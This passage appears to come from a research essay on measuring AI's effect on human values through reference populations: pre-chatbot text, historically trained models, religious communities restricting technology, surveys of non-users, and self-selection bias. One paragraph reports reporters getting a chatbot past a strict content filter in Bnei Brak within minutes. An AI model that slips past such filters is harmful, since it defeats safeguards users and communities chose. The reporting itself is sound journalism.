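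Anyone planning a holdout population could learn from crop refuges. The grower bears the cost of a refuge while the whole district shares the benefit, so compliance needs to be checked if the rule depends on goodwill. The arrangements that lasted required little of the grower.

A crop refuge exists to change the fields around it, and it fails if its moths don't spread into them. A reference population, however, has to keep outside influence out. People who talk to their neighbours are influenced in return, so a community close enough to dilute AI's influence on the majority will probably be too close to serve as a clean comparison.

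### Where people differ from seeds

Unlike seeds in a seed bank, people in a reference population may object to serving as specimens. They also need to read the news and change their minds, although the news can expose them to AI influence.

Stored survey answers also can't be renewed as seeds can. Seed bank staff can grow more wheat from stored wheat, but copying old answers to new disks adds no evidence, and a second survey collects the opinions of people who have changed since the first.

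Reintroduction is possible, but the people involved have to want it. The Myaamia, a Native American people, had lost their last fluent speakers by the 1960s. Members of the community have since relearned the language, largely from dictionaries and manuscripts that missionaries began compiling about three centuries ago, and have invented words for things those writers never saw. Old moral arguments could return in a similar way if living people found them persuasive and worked out how they apply to new cases. The record can't replace those people, and its greatest limitation as a reference is that it contains no answers to questions nobody asked at the time.

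### Text and surveys from before chatbots

The closest human equivalent of a seed bank is text that people wrote before AI could write much of it for them. In *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data*, Burden, Chiodo and colleagues compare text from before 2022 to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air through molten iron, and after the first nuclear explosions in 1945 that air carried traces of radioactive material, so makers of sensitive radiation detectors looked for older steel.

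Burden and colleagues write mainly about the quality of future AI models, but one of their examples also applies to values. If 1 percent of people wear red hats and the rest wear blue ones, a sample of 20 people has an 82 percent chance of containing no red hats. A model trained on such a sample produces text only about blue hats, that text enters the next sample, and red hats become rarer still. Unpopular moral views could disappear from the written record in the same way, even while some people still held them. An older archive would show that those views existed and roughly how common they were in print.

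The comparison with steel is too optimistic in two respects. First, a radiation counter can identify contaminated steel, but methods for detecting AI-written text are not very effective, as Burden and colleagues note. Date stamps are easy to change, so a copy that an independent library made in 2021 is much better evidence of a text's origin. Second, the radioactivity in the air fell after countries stopped testing bombs above ground, and new steel is now clean enough for most purposes, but AI-written text does not decay, and people go on copying it.

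An archive from 2021 predates chatbots but not all AI influence, because recommendation algorithms were selecting what people read on social media long before 2022.

Email and messaging companies also hold much of the older text. Burden and colleagues suggest that an international body could hold such data in trust and charge for access, modeled partly on the treaty under which countries share crop seeds. Private messages would be a richer source on values than published essays, but the people who wrote the messages never agreed to this use.

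An archive can show which arguments people made, in what words, and when an argument first appeared. It is a poor guide to what most people thought, because most people published nothing. Surveys are better for this because they include people who never write in public. Researchers can ask a new sample an old question and compare the answers with the earlier ones. Panel surveys can also interview the same people again. The German Socio-Economic Panel, for example, has interviewed many of the same households since 1984.

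The wording of survey questions becomes dated, though. *Time Machine Experiments* had to reword a 1936 Gallup question about "the birth control movement" because few people today would recognise the campaign it referred to. Each such change makes the old and new answers a little less comparable.

Statistical methods can fill some gaps in the record. According to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), Kim and Lee trained a language model on successive rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. The model predicted individuals' missing answers well, but did less well on questions that had never been in the survey, which is where researchers would need it most.

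### Language models trained only on old text

A more ambitious approach is to train a language model only on text from before a certain date and then ask it new questions. Ranke-4B, by a team of economic historians, is a family of models with 4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946. More recently, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduced Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) introduced a classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840.

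*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on English text from before 1931. Some later text slipped through the filters, so the model has a little information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its conversational training also relied on current AI. A Claude model graded its answers, and after this kind of training an earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Levine and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope to use models trained on old text as judges in future. Until they do, AI's part in shaping talkie limits its use as a reference from before AI.

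Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to prevent this by training their model, TypewriterLM, to converse using answers built almost entirely from words in a given historical passage, although a modern AI still wrote some of the questions. They then asked several such models about historical events. The chat version of talkie gave a fully correct account of 34.5 percent of events before its cutoff, and the better version of TypewriterLM did so for 6.2 percent. Under a looser standard, both also showed some knowledge of just under 1 percent of later events. This low figure is only weak evidence that little later text leaked into the training data, because a model that recalls little of its training data will also show few signs of leakage.

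Luo and colleagues traced one leak, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a journal that a library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. They warn that later social values may also have leaked in and would be harder to detect. This kind of leak is the most damaging for a reference on values. If such a model produces answers that favour married women taking jobs, we cannot easily tell whether they reflect text from 1910 or a stray volume from 1970.

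There is little outside evidence on the models' moral views. *Time Machine Experiments* compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available Gallup polls on eight questions, and the majority view matched on five. The polls were taken after the model's cutoff, some of them decades later. On euthanasia and on spanking children, talkie gave opposing verdicts when the researchers asked repeatedly. The split may reflect real disagreement among writers of the period, which a single answer would have hidden.

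Current commercial models, whose training data includes later accounts of the past, are often better at imitating it. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write passages that could have come from a specified source between 1831 and 1930. On a scale where authentic passages average 90, GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and talkie 32.9. But the commercial models tend to caricature, for instance by making women in novels too pious. The paper also measured the probability each model assigned to real period text, and talkie ranked first among the seven open models tested. This second result probably matters more for research on values, because it concerns what people actually wrote. Both tests rely on published writing, which over-represents the elite.

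A reference for AI's influence needs a cutoff just before ChatGPT, not one as early as 1913, and such models already exist. *Wieszcz-XIX* mentions ChronoGPT, a series with one model for each year from 1999 to 2024, whose makers wanted to test financial forecasts using models that had not seen later text. Researchers could ask the 2021 and 2024 models the same moral questions. Any difference in the answers would show how writing had changed, but not whether AI caused the change.

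To find out why, they would need living people again. *Time Machine Experiments* suggests training a model on one community's writings up to a certain date and testing it against what the community wrote afterwards. Researchers could do this for a community that abstains from AI and for a town full of AI users. If its predictions stayed accurate for the abstaining community but became inaccurate for the town from 2023 onwards, AI would be one plausible explanation.

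## Religious communities that restrict technology

The Amish are probably the first group that comes to mind as an existing community with little AI. This Christian group of more than 400,000 people, nearly all in North America, drives horse-drawn buggies and keeps grid electricity out of its homes. Two other candidates are the Haredim, who are strictly observant Orthodox Jews, and the Hutterites, who own their property in common. All three were restricting technology long before chatbots existed, so researchers would not have to recruit anyone to abstain from AI, although it has already reached at least two of them.

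### How an Amish district decides

An Amish church district has about 30 families and governs itself. The United States has about 2,600 districts, according to Erik German's New York Magazine article *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), and each makes its own decisions about technology. A district's rules, called the Ordnung (German for "order"), cover dress, transport, machinery and much else. They are mostly unwritten because every member knows them.

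Twice a year, before communion, the bishop leads a meeting where the baptised men and women discuss and vote on proposed changes. If two or more people object, the rule stays as it is. Members also have to consider neighbouring districts, which may break off relations with a district that changes too much. A mother who votes for a new machine could lose contact with a daughter who married into a stricter district.

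This procedure slows both the adoption of a technology and the banning of one already in use. If chatbots spread through a district's workshops before anyone raises the matter, a ban would be a change, and two members who rely on a chatbot could presumably block it.

Amish elders often test a new device for a set period before the district decides, according to The Spectator's *What the Amish can teach us about tech*. They discuss its likely effects on family, community and spiritual life, and experiments and compromises follow, according to Prospect. So even a district that rejects a technology may have used it for a while.

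Many of the compromises allow members to use a technology but not to own it. Members may hire a driver, for example, but may not own a car. A family without a telephone in the house can walk to a shared one in a booth, which is inconvenient enough that people still visit their neighbours. Others allow a technology at work but not at home, so a farmer may run a generator in the dairy barn while the house has no electricity.

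Someone who breaks the rules may have to confess in front of the congregation. A baptised member who refuses to comply can face excommunication and shunning, in which even relatives limit their contact.

Districts with similar rules form groups called affiliations, and these differ widely:

| | Swartzentruber | Holmes County | Lancaster | Kalona | Share of all Amish using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
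| Tractor for fieldwork | No | No | No | Yes | 6% |
| Milking machine | No | No | Yes | Yes | 35% |
| Mechanical refrigerator | No | Some | Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Indoor flush toilet | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| Chain saw | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% |
| Motorised washing machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 97% |

The rules change over time, so the table is only a rough guide. But Amish districts already differ on refrigerators and will probably differ on chatbots too, so researchers would have to record the rules of each district they studied.

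### What happens in practice

Starting in 2012, the media scholar Lindsay Ems spent three years studying Amish settlements in Indiana and interviewed about 30 of their business and religious leaders. In *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, she describes a settlement where roughly 100 construction crews left for work each day and needed a way to phone home. Many members had already bought mobile phones. Some ministers wanted them to give the phones up, fearing that private texts would lead to affairs and smartphones to pornography.

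The settlement's answer was the "black-box phone", a landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the mobile network and draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. The crew shares it, everyone can hear the call, and it cannot send texts or open websites. Amish businesses can also buy a word processor with no internet connection, which a horse-and-buggy Mennonite designed in 2005, or use a service that delivers email by fax. Ems (2021) points out in *Virtually Amish* that other Amish businesses pass their online tasks to outsiders, much as they already pay outsiders for transport and accounting.

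Some members break the rules. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She sees this as a freedom to adapt that still respects shared values. David Weaver-Zercher, a historian who reviewed her book in *Tech-savvy Amish* (Anabaptist World), is less convinced. He compares these members to a son who shows respect for his father's rules by breaking them only when his father isn't looking. He also describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against the internet but seldom stop business owners who use it discreetly, and he notes that a smartphone is easier to hide than a car.

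A district's rules are therefore a poor measure of its insulation, and researchers would have to ask what people actually do. Ems did her fieldwork before ChatGPT and mostly interviewed leaders, so her work doesn't show how a farmhand or a mother at home uses AI. In a review of *Virtually Amish*, Nolt (2023) suggested continuing the study over time, which would also give researchers some of the before-and-after evidence they need.

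### Chatbots in Holmes County

German visited the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio, the American county with the highest concentration of Amish people. Their church forbids smartphones and social media but allows flip phones, electric bicycles, solar power and filtered internet access. The men German interviewed use chatbots to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets, according to Harrison Dupré's summary, *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, told German that he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail.

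His relative Lewis Wengerd, 21, had to research an excavating machine without a computer at hand, Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* recounts. He used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, a number that connects callers to a spoken version of the chatbot. A ban on smartphones doesn't prevent such calls, and to anyone watching they look like any other phone call.

Marcus Yoder, a historian at the local Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, estimates that fewer than half of the county's Amish have internet access and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. In a settlement of about 40,000, that would be fewer than 2,000 people, or under 5 percent. Yoder is well placed to judge, but his estimate is not based on a survey. It leaves out anyone who has used a chatbot only by calling it on the phone, and it may miss teenagers, some of whom can get smartphones more easily than their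 parents can.

How people use AI matters as well as how much they use it. Checking a contract probably does little to change anyone's moral views. John Wengerd, 19, told German that he can't lie in bed asking a chatbot questions, because when he goes home he is "riding a horse or feeding chickens." But AI use can spread from work to personal life. Daniel Wengerd, a minister who helped decide his congregation's technology rules, used ChatGPT to write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him. German calls the family "one clan of early adopters", so their habits are not a guide to the rest of the county.

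### Haredi rulings on AI

Haredim mostly live in their own neighbourhoods in Israel and the New York area. Many are Hasidim, who belong to dynasties, each led by a rabbi called a rebbe. Like the Amish, Haredim have no central authority, but a rebbe or group of rabbis can issue a ruling to thousands of followers without a vote.

Haredi communities' experience with the internet does not suggest that a ban on AI will hold. In 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The leaders originally wanted a total ban but soon settled for filters, according to Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* An industry grew to supply "kosher" phones, which filter the internet or have no browser. In Israel, the share of Haredim who use the internet more than doubled between 2008 and 2021, to two thirds, according to Wrobel's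 *Internet Use Among Haredi Jews in Israel More Than Doubled Since 2008* (2021). The Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022), a telephone survey of 795 people, put the share at around 80 percent.

Rulings on AI began soon after ChatGPT appeared. More than a dozen rabbis of the Skver dynasty prohibited AI outright, according to JTA's *Skver Hasidic movement bans use of artificial intelligence*. Within days, a member of Chabad, a Hasidic movement that uses technology heavily, launched Kosher.Chat. Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025) describes it as essentially a filtered ChatGPT. Israel National News reported that in 2025 the Karlin-Stolin dynasty banned teenagers from using AI on their own and told adults to use it only for specific, necessary information.

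In January 2026, leaders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious colleges met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Their immediate worry was that people could now reach AI services by text or voice from phones with no internet access, as Lewis Wengerd's phone call illustrates. In Israel a rabbis' committee blocks unwanted telephone numbers, but the United States has no equivalent, according to Israel National News. The rabbis planned a communal fast and discussed promoting phones that block AI services. *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) reports that other Haredim mocked the plan and argued that AI has kosher uses. In May the leader of one of the two branches of Satmar, the largest Hasidic group, warned that users of AI were "descending directly into hell", according to Tikvah (2026).

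The Gur dynasty's ban is perhaps the most carefully designed. In February, *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (Israel National News, 2026) reported that followers may not hold any dialogue with an AI, even for work, or use automated customer service that relies on one. With approval, they may use tools that only produce an output, such as an image. Researchers might choose a similar rule for a holdout population, because the experiments that changed people's moral judgements did so through conversation. The Amish distinction between workshop and home is less useful for this purpose, since a chatbot can argue with someone in either place.

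It is unclear how many people obey the restrictions. NEWSru.co.il's *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language report, cites an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University. Of the ultra-Orthodox Americans who responded, 94 percent used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it questions about Jewish law. Because the survey was informal, it may well have attracted the people who use the internet most. But the founder of a group that filters devices for Haredim also admitted that the group could not yet control AI effectively.

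*The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) describes how reporters from the Israeli outlet Shomrim tested a filter at a public computer centre in the Haredi city of Bnei Brak. Within minutes, they got a chatbot past the strictest available setting. When they posed as a student who felt he should join the army against his rabbis' wishes, the chatbot encouraged them to enlist and gave them the contact details of people who could help. The reporters were trying to defeat the filter, which an ordinary user might not do. But a Haredi man called David told Shomrim that almost everyone in his very conservative community consults ChatGPT, and that several friends had removed their stricter filters because these made AI useless for work.

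### Hutterites and conservative Mennonites

The Hutterites come from the same sixteenth-century religious movement as the Amish but live very differently. They have more than 500 farming colonies of around 100 people each, mostly on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States. Each colony owns its land, buildings and machinery in common. Many colonies forbid television and filter the internet, but they farm with some of the most modern equipment available, so they may start using AI in a tractor or barn controller without ever discussing chatbots. There appears to be no published survey of how many Hutterites use chatbots.

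When a Hutterite colony grows too large, it buys land and divides in two, and some colonies draw lots to decide which half moves. The two colonies start with closely related families, the same beliefs and the same rules. If one later accepted chatbots and the other refused, comparing them could be valuable to researchers because they would be better matched than almost any two towns.

Conservative Mennonites, another related group, usually write their rules down, so a researcher could date a change in them, which is difficult with an unwritten Ordnung. Many of these Mennonites drive cars and run ordinary businesses. This makes them more like their neighbours than the Amish are, but also more likely to encounter AI at work.

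### How well they would serve as references

The Amish have a large advantage over the Haredim as a reference, because far fewer of them seem to use AI. In the earlier example about ageing parents, AI moved its users by 6 points. Suppose it moves Amish and Haredi users by the same amount. If 5 percent of a community uses AI, the community's average moves by 0.3 points, and a comparison with AI users shows an effect of 5.7 points instead of 6. If 94 percent use it, the average moves by 5.64 points, and the comparison shows an effect of only 0.36. Researchers would wrongly conclude that AI had hardly changed anyone. (These figures count only direct use. Influence through customers, newspapers and relatives would come on top.)

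None of the groups closely resembles the wider population, and using the Amish to represent everyone introduces its own bias. It is also hard to assume parallel trends for groups such as Israeli Haredim while Israel debates whether to end their exemption from military service. The survey questions may not suit these groups either. Amish families commonly build a small house for the grandparents beside their own, so most would probably score near 100 on the question about ageing parents, leaving little room for an increase. The question hardly makes sense in a Hutterite colony, which houses all its members.

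The Haredim are probably the easiest to survey, since pollsters can already reach hundreds of them by telephone. But their answers may be guarded; one leader would speak to Keene only anonymously, because appearing in a non-Haredi publication could damage his relationships in the community. Amish districts do not admit outsiders to their council meetings. An Amish shopkeeper gave Michigan Public (2013) only his first name, because some communities consider it showing off to use a full name in the media.

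A more promising approach might be to compare Amish districts with one another. Two districts in Holmes County share a religion, a dialect, a kind of schooling and local timber prices. If one allows chatbots and the other forbids them, comparing the two avoids most of the differences between the Amish and everyone else. At present, however, too few people use AI for this to work. If AI shifted 5 percent of a district's members by 6 points on an index with a standard deviation of 20, the district's average would shift by only 0.3 points. Researchers would need about 70,000 people per group to detect this reliably, and the whole settlement has 40,000. They would have to follow individual users or wait until more people used AI. Even then, the findings might not apply to people who aren't Amish.

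### What makes a restriction last

A restriction is easier to keep when everyone adopts it. A teenager who is the only one to give up messaging loses touch with friends, but in a district where nobody sends messages, people keep visiting each other. Voting on their rules may also help the Amish keep them. Louis Keene, who reported on the Lakewood meeting, told Byron that "you have to create rules that people will follow", or it doesn't matter how strict the rabbi is. The large gap between the Amish and Haredi figures fits this explanation, but there are other possible explanations. Online commerce supports many Haredi families, while many Amish work in farming and construction.

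People also need a permitted way to earn a living. Construction crews could accept the black-box phone because it let them keep working. David's friends removed filters that prevented them from working. Growers of Bt crops behaved similarly.

Members of all these groups lose a lot by leaving. An excommunicated Amish person may lose the company of family and friends, and a Hutterite who leaves has no claim to a share of the colony's property, a rule Canada's Supreme Court upheld in 1970 in *Hofer v. Hofer*. The threat of these losses holds the community together but doesn't protect any particular rule. The Lancaster Amish, for example, practise strict shunning but are fairly liberal about technology. The threat also keeps in some people who privately disagree, so researchers should not take obedience as a sign of what members believe.

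AI can make it easier to leave a religious community. Malki, a 21-year-old who grew up in an insular Hasidic community, told Shomrim that she had consulted a chatbot about jobs, relationships and how to tell her parents she was leaving. If the members whom AI influences most tend to leave, a survey of those who remain will make the community look unaffected. Researchers would have to keep interviewing people after they left, just as drug trials keep tracking patients who stop taking the drug.

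Separate schools limit both what children learn and whom they meet. Amish children usually finish school after the eighth grade, at about 14, as their teachers did. The US Supreme Court protected this practice in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Haredi men may study religious texts well into adulthood. Spiriton suggests that AI tools could weaken this barrier too, by teaching Haredim the mathematics and languages that their leaders prefer to leave out.

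Members also need a reason to accept the inconvenience, and in these communities the reason is religious. The sociologist Donald Kraybill told Michigan Public that the Amish see themselves as pilgrims on the way to heaven and believe they could lose that goal if they became too involved in this world. The Lakewood rabbis argued that effort is part of what makes Torah study holy, so using a machine to get the answer defeats the purpose of studying. They also feared that people who get used to agreeable chatbots will cope badly with disagreement at home.

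These groups restrict technology for their own reasons, not to provide a check on other people's values, so their rules only partly match what a researcher would want. The groups exclude television and high schools, which a good reference population would share with everyone else, and some allow chatbots for business. When an Amish district votes on AI, its members will consider their families, their livelihoods and their church. If they allow it, researchers relying on that district will have to find another.

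## How people who avoid AI differ from everyone else

Members of strict religious communities are a small minority of the people who do without AI. In February 2026, 51 percent of American adults said they never use a chatbot, according to Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people. That is well over 100 million people who could belong to a reference population. But whatever led them to avoid chatbots may also affect their values, a problem researchers call self-selection.

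### Americans who never use chatbots

Age makes the largest difference. Among people aged 65 and over, 77 percent never use chatbots, compared with 34 percent of those under 30. Use also rises with income. The full report on the same survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), puts it at 66 percent among upper-income adults and 41 percent among lower-income adults. Democrats and Republicans use chatbots at almost the same rate, so party affiliation, at least, should do little to skew a comparison of users with non-users.

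Pew asked non-users about five possible reasons:

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

The group of non-users has been shrinking quickly, although only 5 percent of them thought it very or extremely likely that they would start within a year, and 40 percent thought it not at all likely. In August 2024, about two thirds of adults had never used a chatbot. Pew has since changed the wording of its question, so that figure is not strictly comparable with the later one, but the two suggest a fall of about 11 percentage points a year. Non-users' predictions match that pace only if the 16 percent who said "somewhat likely" also start.

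The survey may also miss some of the most committed abstainers. Pew interviewed 4,930 of the 5,119 respondents online. It adjusts its results for how often people use the internet, but the few infrequent users who join a survey panel may not be typical of other infrequent users.

### Refusal, indifference and lack of skill

Pew's list did not include a moral objection, so its figures cannot show how many people refuse to use AI on principle. Eurostat asked non-users in the European Union for their one main reason, and 64 percent said they had no need for generative AI (*Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, 2026). Another 14 percent weren't sure how to use it, 9 percent didn't know such tools existed, and 7 percent named privacy or security. Many people evidently have worries about AI that are not what keeps them from using it.

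Ethical objections seem to matter more where AI is readily available. Kemp (2026) reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees in *AI in the Workplace*. In organisations that provide AI tools, 43 percent of employees who never used them said they were ethically opposed to using them, as did 25 percent of those who used them infrequently. Some people therefore use AI despite objecting to it.

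Moral objections also tend to last. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, most participants did not oppose AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. A later version, by de Mello and colleagues, compared people's convictions with their behaviour. According to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), scoring one standard deviation higher on moralisation predicted 42 percent less use of AI, and the researchers had measured some convictions up to 573 days before the behaviour.

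Objections to AI's performance are less durable than objections on principle. Simon Friis and James Riley surveyed Americans about 940 occupations for a working paper quoted in the blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, resistance based on accuracy, cost or speed weakened as people considered more capable AI, and only a small set of occupations stayed off limits on principle. People who avoid chatbots because chatbots make mistakes will therefore probably not avoid them for long.

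People who refuse AI on principle are the most likely to keep abstaining, but their principles also make them differ from everyone else, which creates a dilemma for anyone recruiting a reference population. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons that scientists who program gave for avoiding AI. The most common was environmental damage, with 25 mentions, followed by the practices of AI companies, with 24. A reference population of such people would probably care more about the climate than AI users do, and a researcher could mistakenly conclude that AI had made its users care less.

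People who are simply uninterested in AI may have more ordinary values, but they may start using a chatbot when an employer or a new phone gives them one. People who lack the skill to use AI differ from users in other ways. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers for *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, and 40 percent of the non-users cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle. Of all the non-users, 41 percent were 65 or older, compared with 16 percent of users, and 54 percent were graduates, compared with 73 percent of users.

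Self-selection also affected who answered that survey. Savoldi and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media, mailing lists and newspapers, and 80 percent of them had used a generative AI chatbot in the past year. Eurostat found that only 20 percent of people in Italy had used generative AI in the previous three months. The longer period explains some of this fourfold difference, but most of it probably arose because people who use AI are more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it.

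### An experiment that lost its no-AI condition

Self-selection can affect even a randomized experiment, because people can opt out. This happened when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In an earlier study, from early 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent.

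In August 2025, METR (2026) began a new study with 57 developers, 10 of them from the original group. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

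METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some developers away, though METR believes the developers' rising expectations of AI mattered more.

The returning developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new recruits took an estimated 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result clearly shows that AI helped.

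METR considers these estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saves, because the missing developers and tasks were mostly those for which people expected AI to help most. For example, if AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the others, the average saving is 25 percent. If the developer holds back two of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the average over the remaining eight falls to about 19 percent.

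A holdout population could have the same problem. If the people whose values AI has changed most are the least willing to give it up, a study of holdouts will underestimate AI's effect. This seems plausible for people who confide in a chatbot every night. But the direction of the bias would be harder to establish than it was for METR, because developers have some idea of how much time AI saves them, while few people could say how much it has changed their values.

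### How much a small group can reveal about everyone

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error that self-selection causes. Suppose researchers use the average answer in some group to estimate the average in the whole population. The bias, meaning the group's average minus the population's, is

bias = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the group's share of the population, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between belonging to the group and the answer. If each person is assigned a 1 for belonging to the group and a 0 otherwise, the bias equals the covariance between this number and the answer, divided by f. The covariance is ρ times the two standard deviations, which are σ for the answers and √(f(1 − f)) for the ones and zeros. Dividing by f gives the formula.

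Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts the Amish population of North America at 421,200, including children and some settlements in Canada. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Growth in the U.S. Resident Population* puts the American population at 341.8 million. If we treat the Amish as part of that population, f is about 0.0012 and the square root is about 28.5. With ρ at 0.01, the bias is 0.01 × 28.5, or about 0.28 standard deviations. On an index with a standard deviation of 20, that is 5.7 points, almost as large as the 6-point effect of AI in the example about ageing parents.

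The average of n randomly chosen people typically differs from the population's average by σ/√n, which is 0.29 standard deviations for 12 people. So even if every Amish person answered the survey, their average would be about as good a guide to the national average as that of 12 Americans picked at random.

This result is less of a discovery than it sounds, because the formula only restates how far the group's average lies from the population's. Setting ρ at 0.01 already assumes a distance of 0.28 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question that divides the country evenly, that distance would mean that 64 percent of the Amish said yes. Even if every Amish person gave the same answer to such a question, ρ would only be about 0.035, so 0.01 is not as negligible as it looks. The same is true of the Italian survey, where a ρ of just over 0.009 is enough to turn 20 percent of people using AI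 into 80 percent, if Italy has about 50 million adults.

The true value could also be much higher. If the Amish averaged 90 on the ageing-parents index and the population averaged 60, the two averages would be 1.5 standard deviations apart. One American picked at random would then usually be closer to the national average than the Amish average is.

Researchers therefore need an outside benchmark to estimate ρ, because the group itself contains no non-members to compare with. Meng used the result of the 2016 American presidential election to check a large survey of voters, and found a ρ of about −0.005 for supporting Donald Trump. At that value, the answers of 2.3 million people would be about as informative as a random sample of 400. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) points out, for surveys of vaccination, that errors in the benchmark also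 matter. For AI and values, the ideal benchmark would be what people would value now if they had never been exposed to AI, which cannot be observed. Surveys from before chatbots are only a partial substitute.

### When the differences do not cancel

The Amish could still be useful if researchers compare changes over time, since difference-in-differences cancels a constant gap of any size. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had applied Meng's formula to vaccination surveys, makes the related objection that ρ does not help to judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends.

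Meng's formula applies to changes if each person's answer is replaced by the amount it would have changed without AI. ρ is then the correlation between belonging to the group and that change. It can be zero for a group with very unusual values and large for a group whose values were ordinary to begin with. If ρ were 0.005 for the Amish and the changes had a standard deviation of 10 points, the comparison would be off by 1.4 points.

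Age alone could produce such an error, because ordinary non-users tend to be older than users. If 23 percent of American adults are 65 or older, Pew's figures imply that this age group makes up about 35 percent of non-users but only 11 percent of users. Suppose that, without AI, rising care costs would raise scores on the ageing-parents index by 2 points among older people and 5 points among younger people. Non-users' scores would then rise by about 4.0 points on average and users' by 4.7, so AI would appear to have added 0.7 points even if it had no effect.

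### Weighting and matching

Weighting can correct this particular error. Researchers count each older non-user as 0.31 of a person and each younger one as 1.37, so that the non-users have the same age mix as the users. The weighted average for non-users is then also 4.7, and the false effect disappears. The average also becomes less precise, because it depends more on the answers of the people with high weights. In this example, a weighted sample of 1,000 non-users is about as precise as an unweighted sample of 800.

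Weighting works only if users and non-users of the same age would have changed in the same way. Researchers can add education, income and religion to the weights, but people who match on all of them may still differ. Chatbot use is much higher among Asian adults (70 percent) than among White adults (46 percent), and Pew Research Center's *Racial and ethnic differences in how adults use and view AI* (2026) notes that the difference persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education. Researchers can easily add race, but it is harder to add whatever makes one 25-year-old refuse AI and another embrace it, because they must identify it and measure it before AI can change it.

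Weighting also cannot make up for people who are missing altogether. Because Amish schooling ends early, researchers who survey an Amish district will learn little about how university graduates' values would have changed, however they weight the answers.

With matching, researchers pair each abstainer with an AI user who is similar in traits such as age, schooling and occupation, and drop anyone who has no counterpart. This avoids giving a few unusual people very large weights. But the result applies only to the matched users, and in a comparison with the Amish those would mostly be rural, religious people who left school early.

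Matching people on their earlier values too can create a false effect. Suppose a community averages 90 on the index and AI users average 60, and researchers match people from both groups who scored 75. That score is unusually low for the community and unusually high for the users, and some of the people matched only scored 75 because they answered lower or higher than usual that day. If answers correlate at 0.8 from one survey to the next, the community members will average 78 the next time and the users 72, even if nobody's values have changed. AI would appear to have lowered its users' scores by 6 points. Averaging several earlier surveys before matching, if they exist, reduces the problem.

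### Reporting a range

When researchers cannot remove a bias, they can report a range of possible effects. Without any assumptions, the range is too wide to be useful. If AI users now average 70 on an index from 0 to 100, they might have averaged anything from 0 to 100 without AI, so AI's effect lies between −30 and +70 points.

A more useful range comes from how the groups behaved before AI. In the example, the estimated effect was 6 points. Suppose that before chatbots, the changes in the two groups never differed by more than 2 points over a period of the same length. If they would have differed by no more than that since then without AI, the effect of AI is between 4 and 8 points. If the difference could have been twice as large, the range is 2 to 10 points, and if it could have been three times as large, the range is 0 to 12. These ranges show how badly the assumption of parallel trends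 would have to fail before the finding disappeared.

Choosing the multiple is still a matter of judgment, and a decade of little change may be a poor guide to the 2020s. The method also needs several surveys of both groups from before 2022. Most abstaining communities have no such surveys, so researchers would have to use the earlier differences from another group and assume that it was similar.

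### Paying people chosen at random

Researchers could instead draw people at random from the whole population and offer a random half money to give up AI. To avoid METR's difficulty, they should compare everyone who received the offer, including those who turned it down, with everyone who did not. The two halves then differ only by chance and by the offer.

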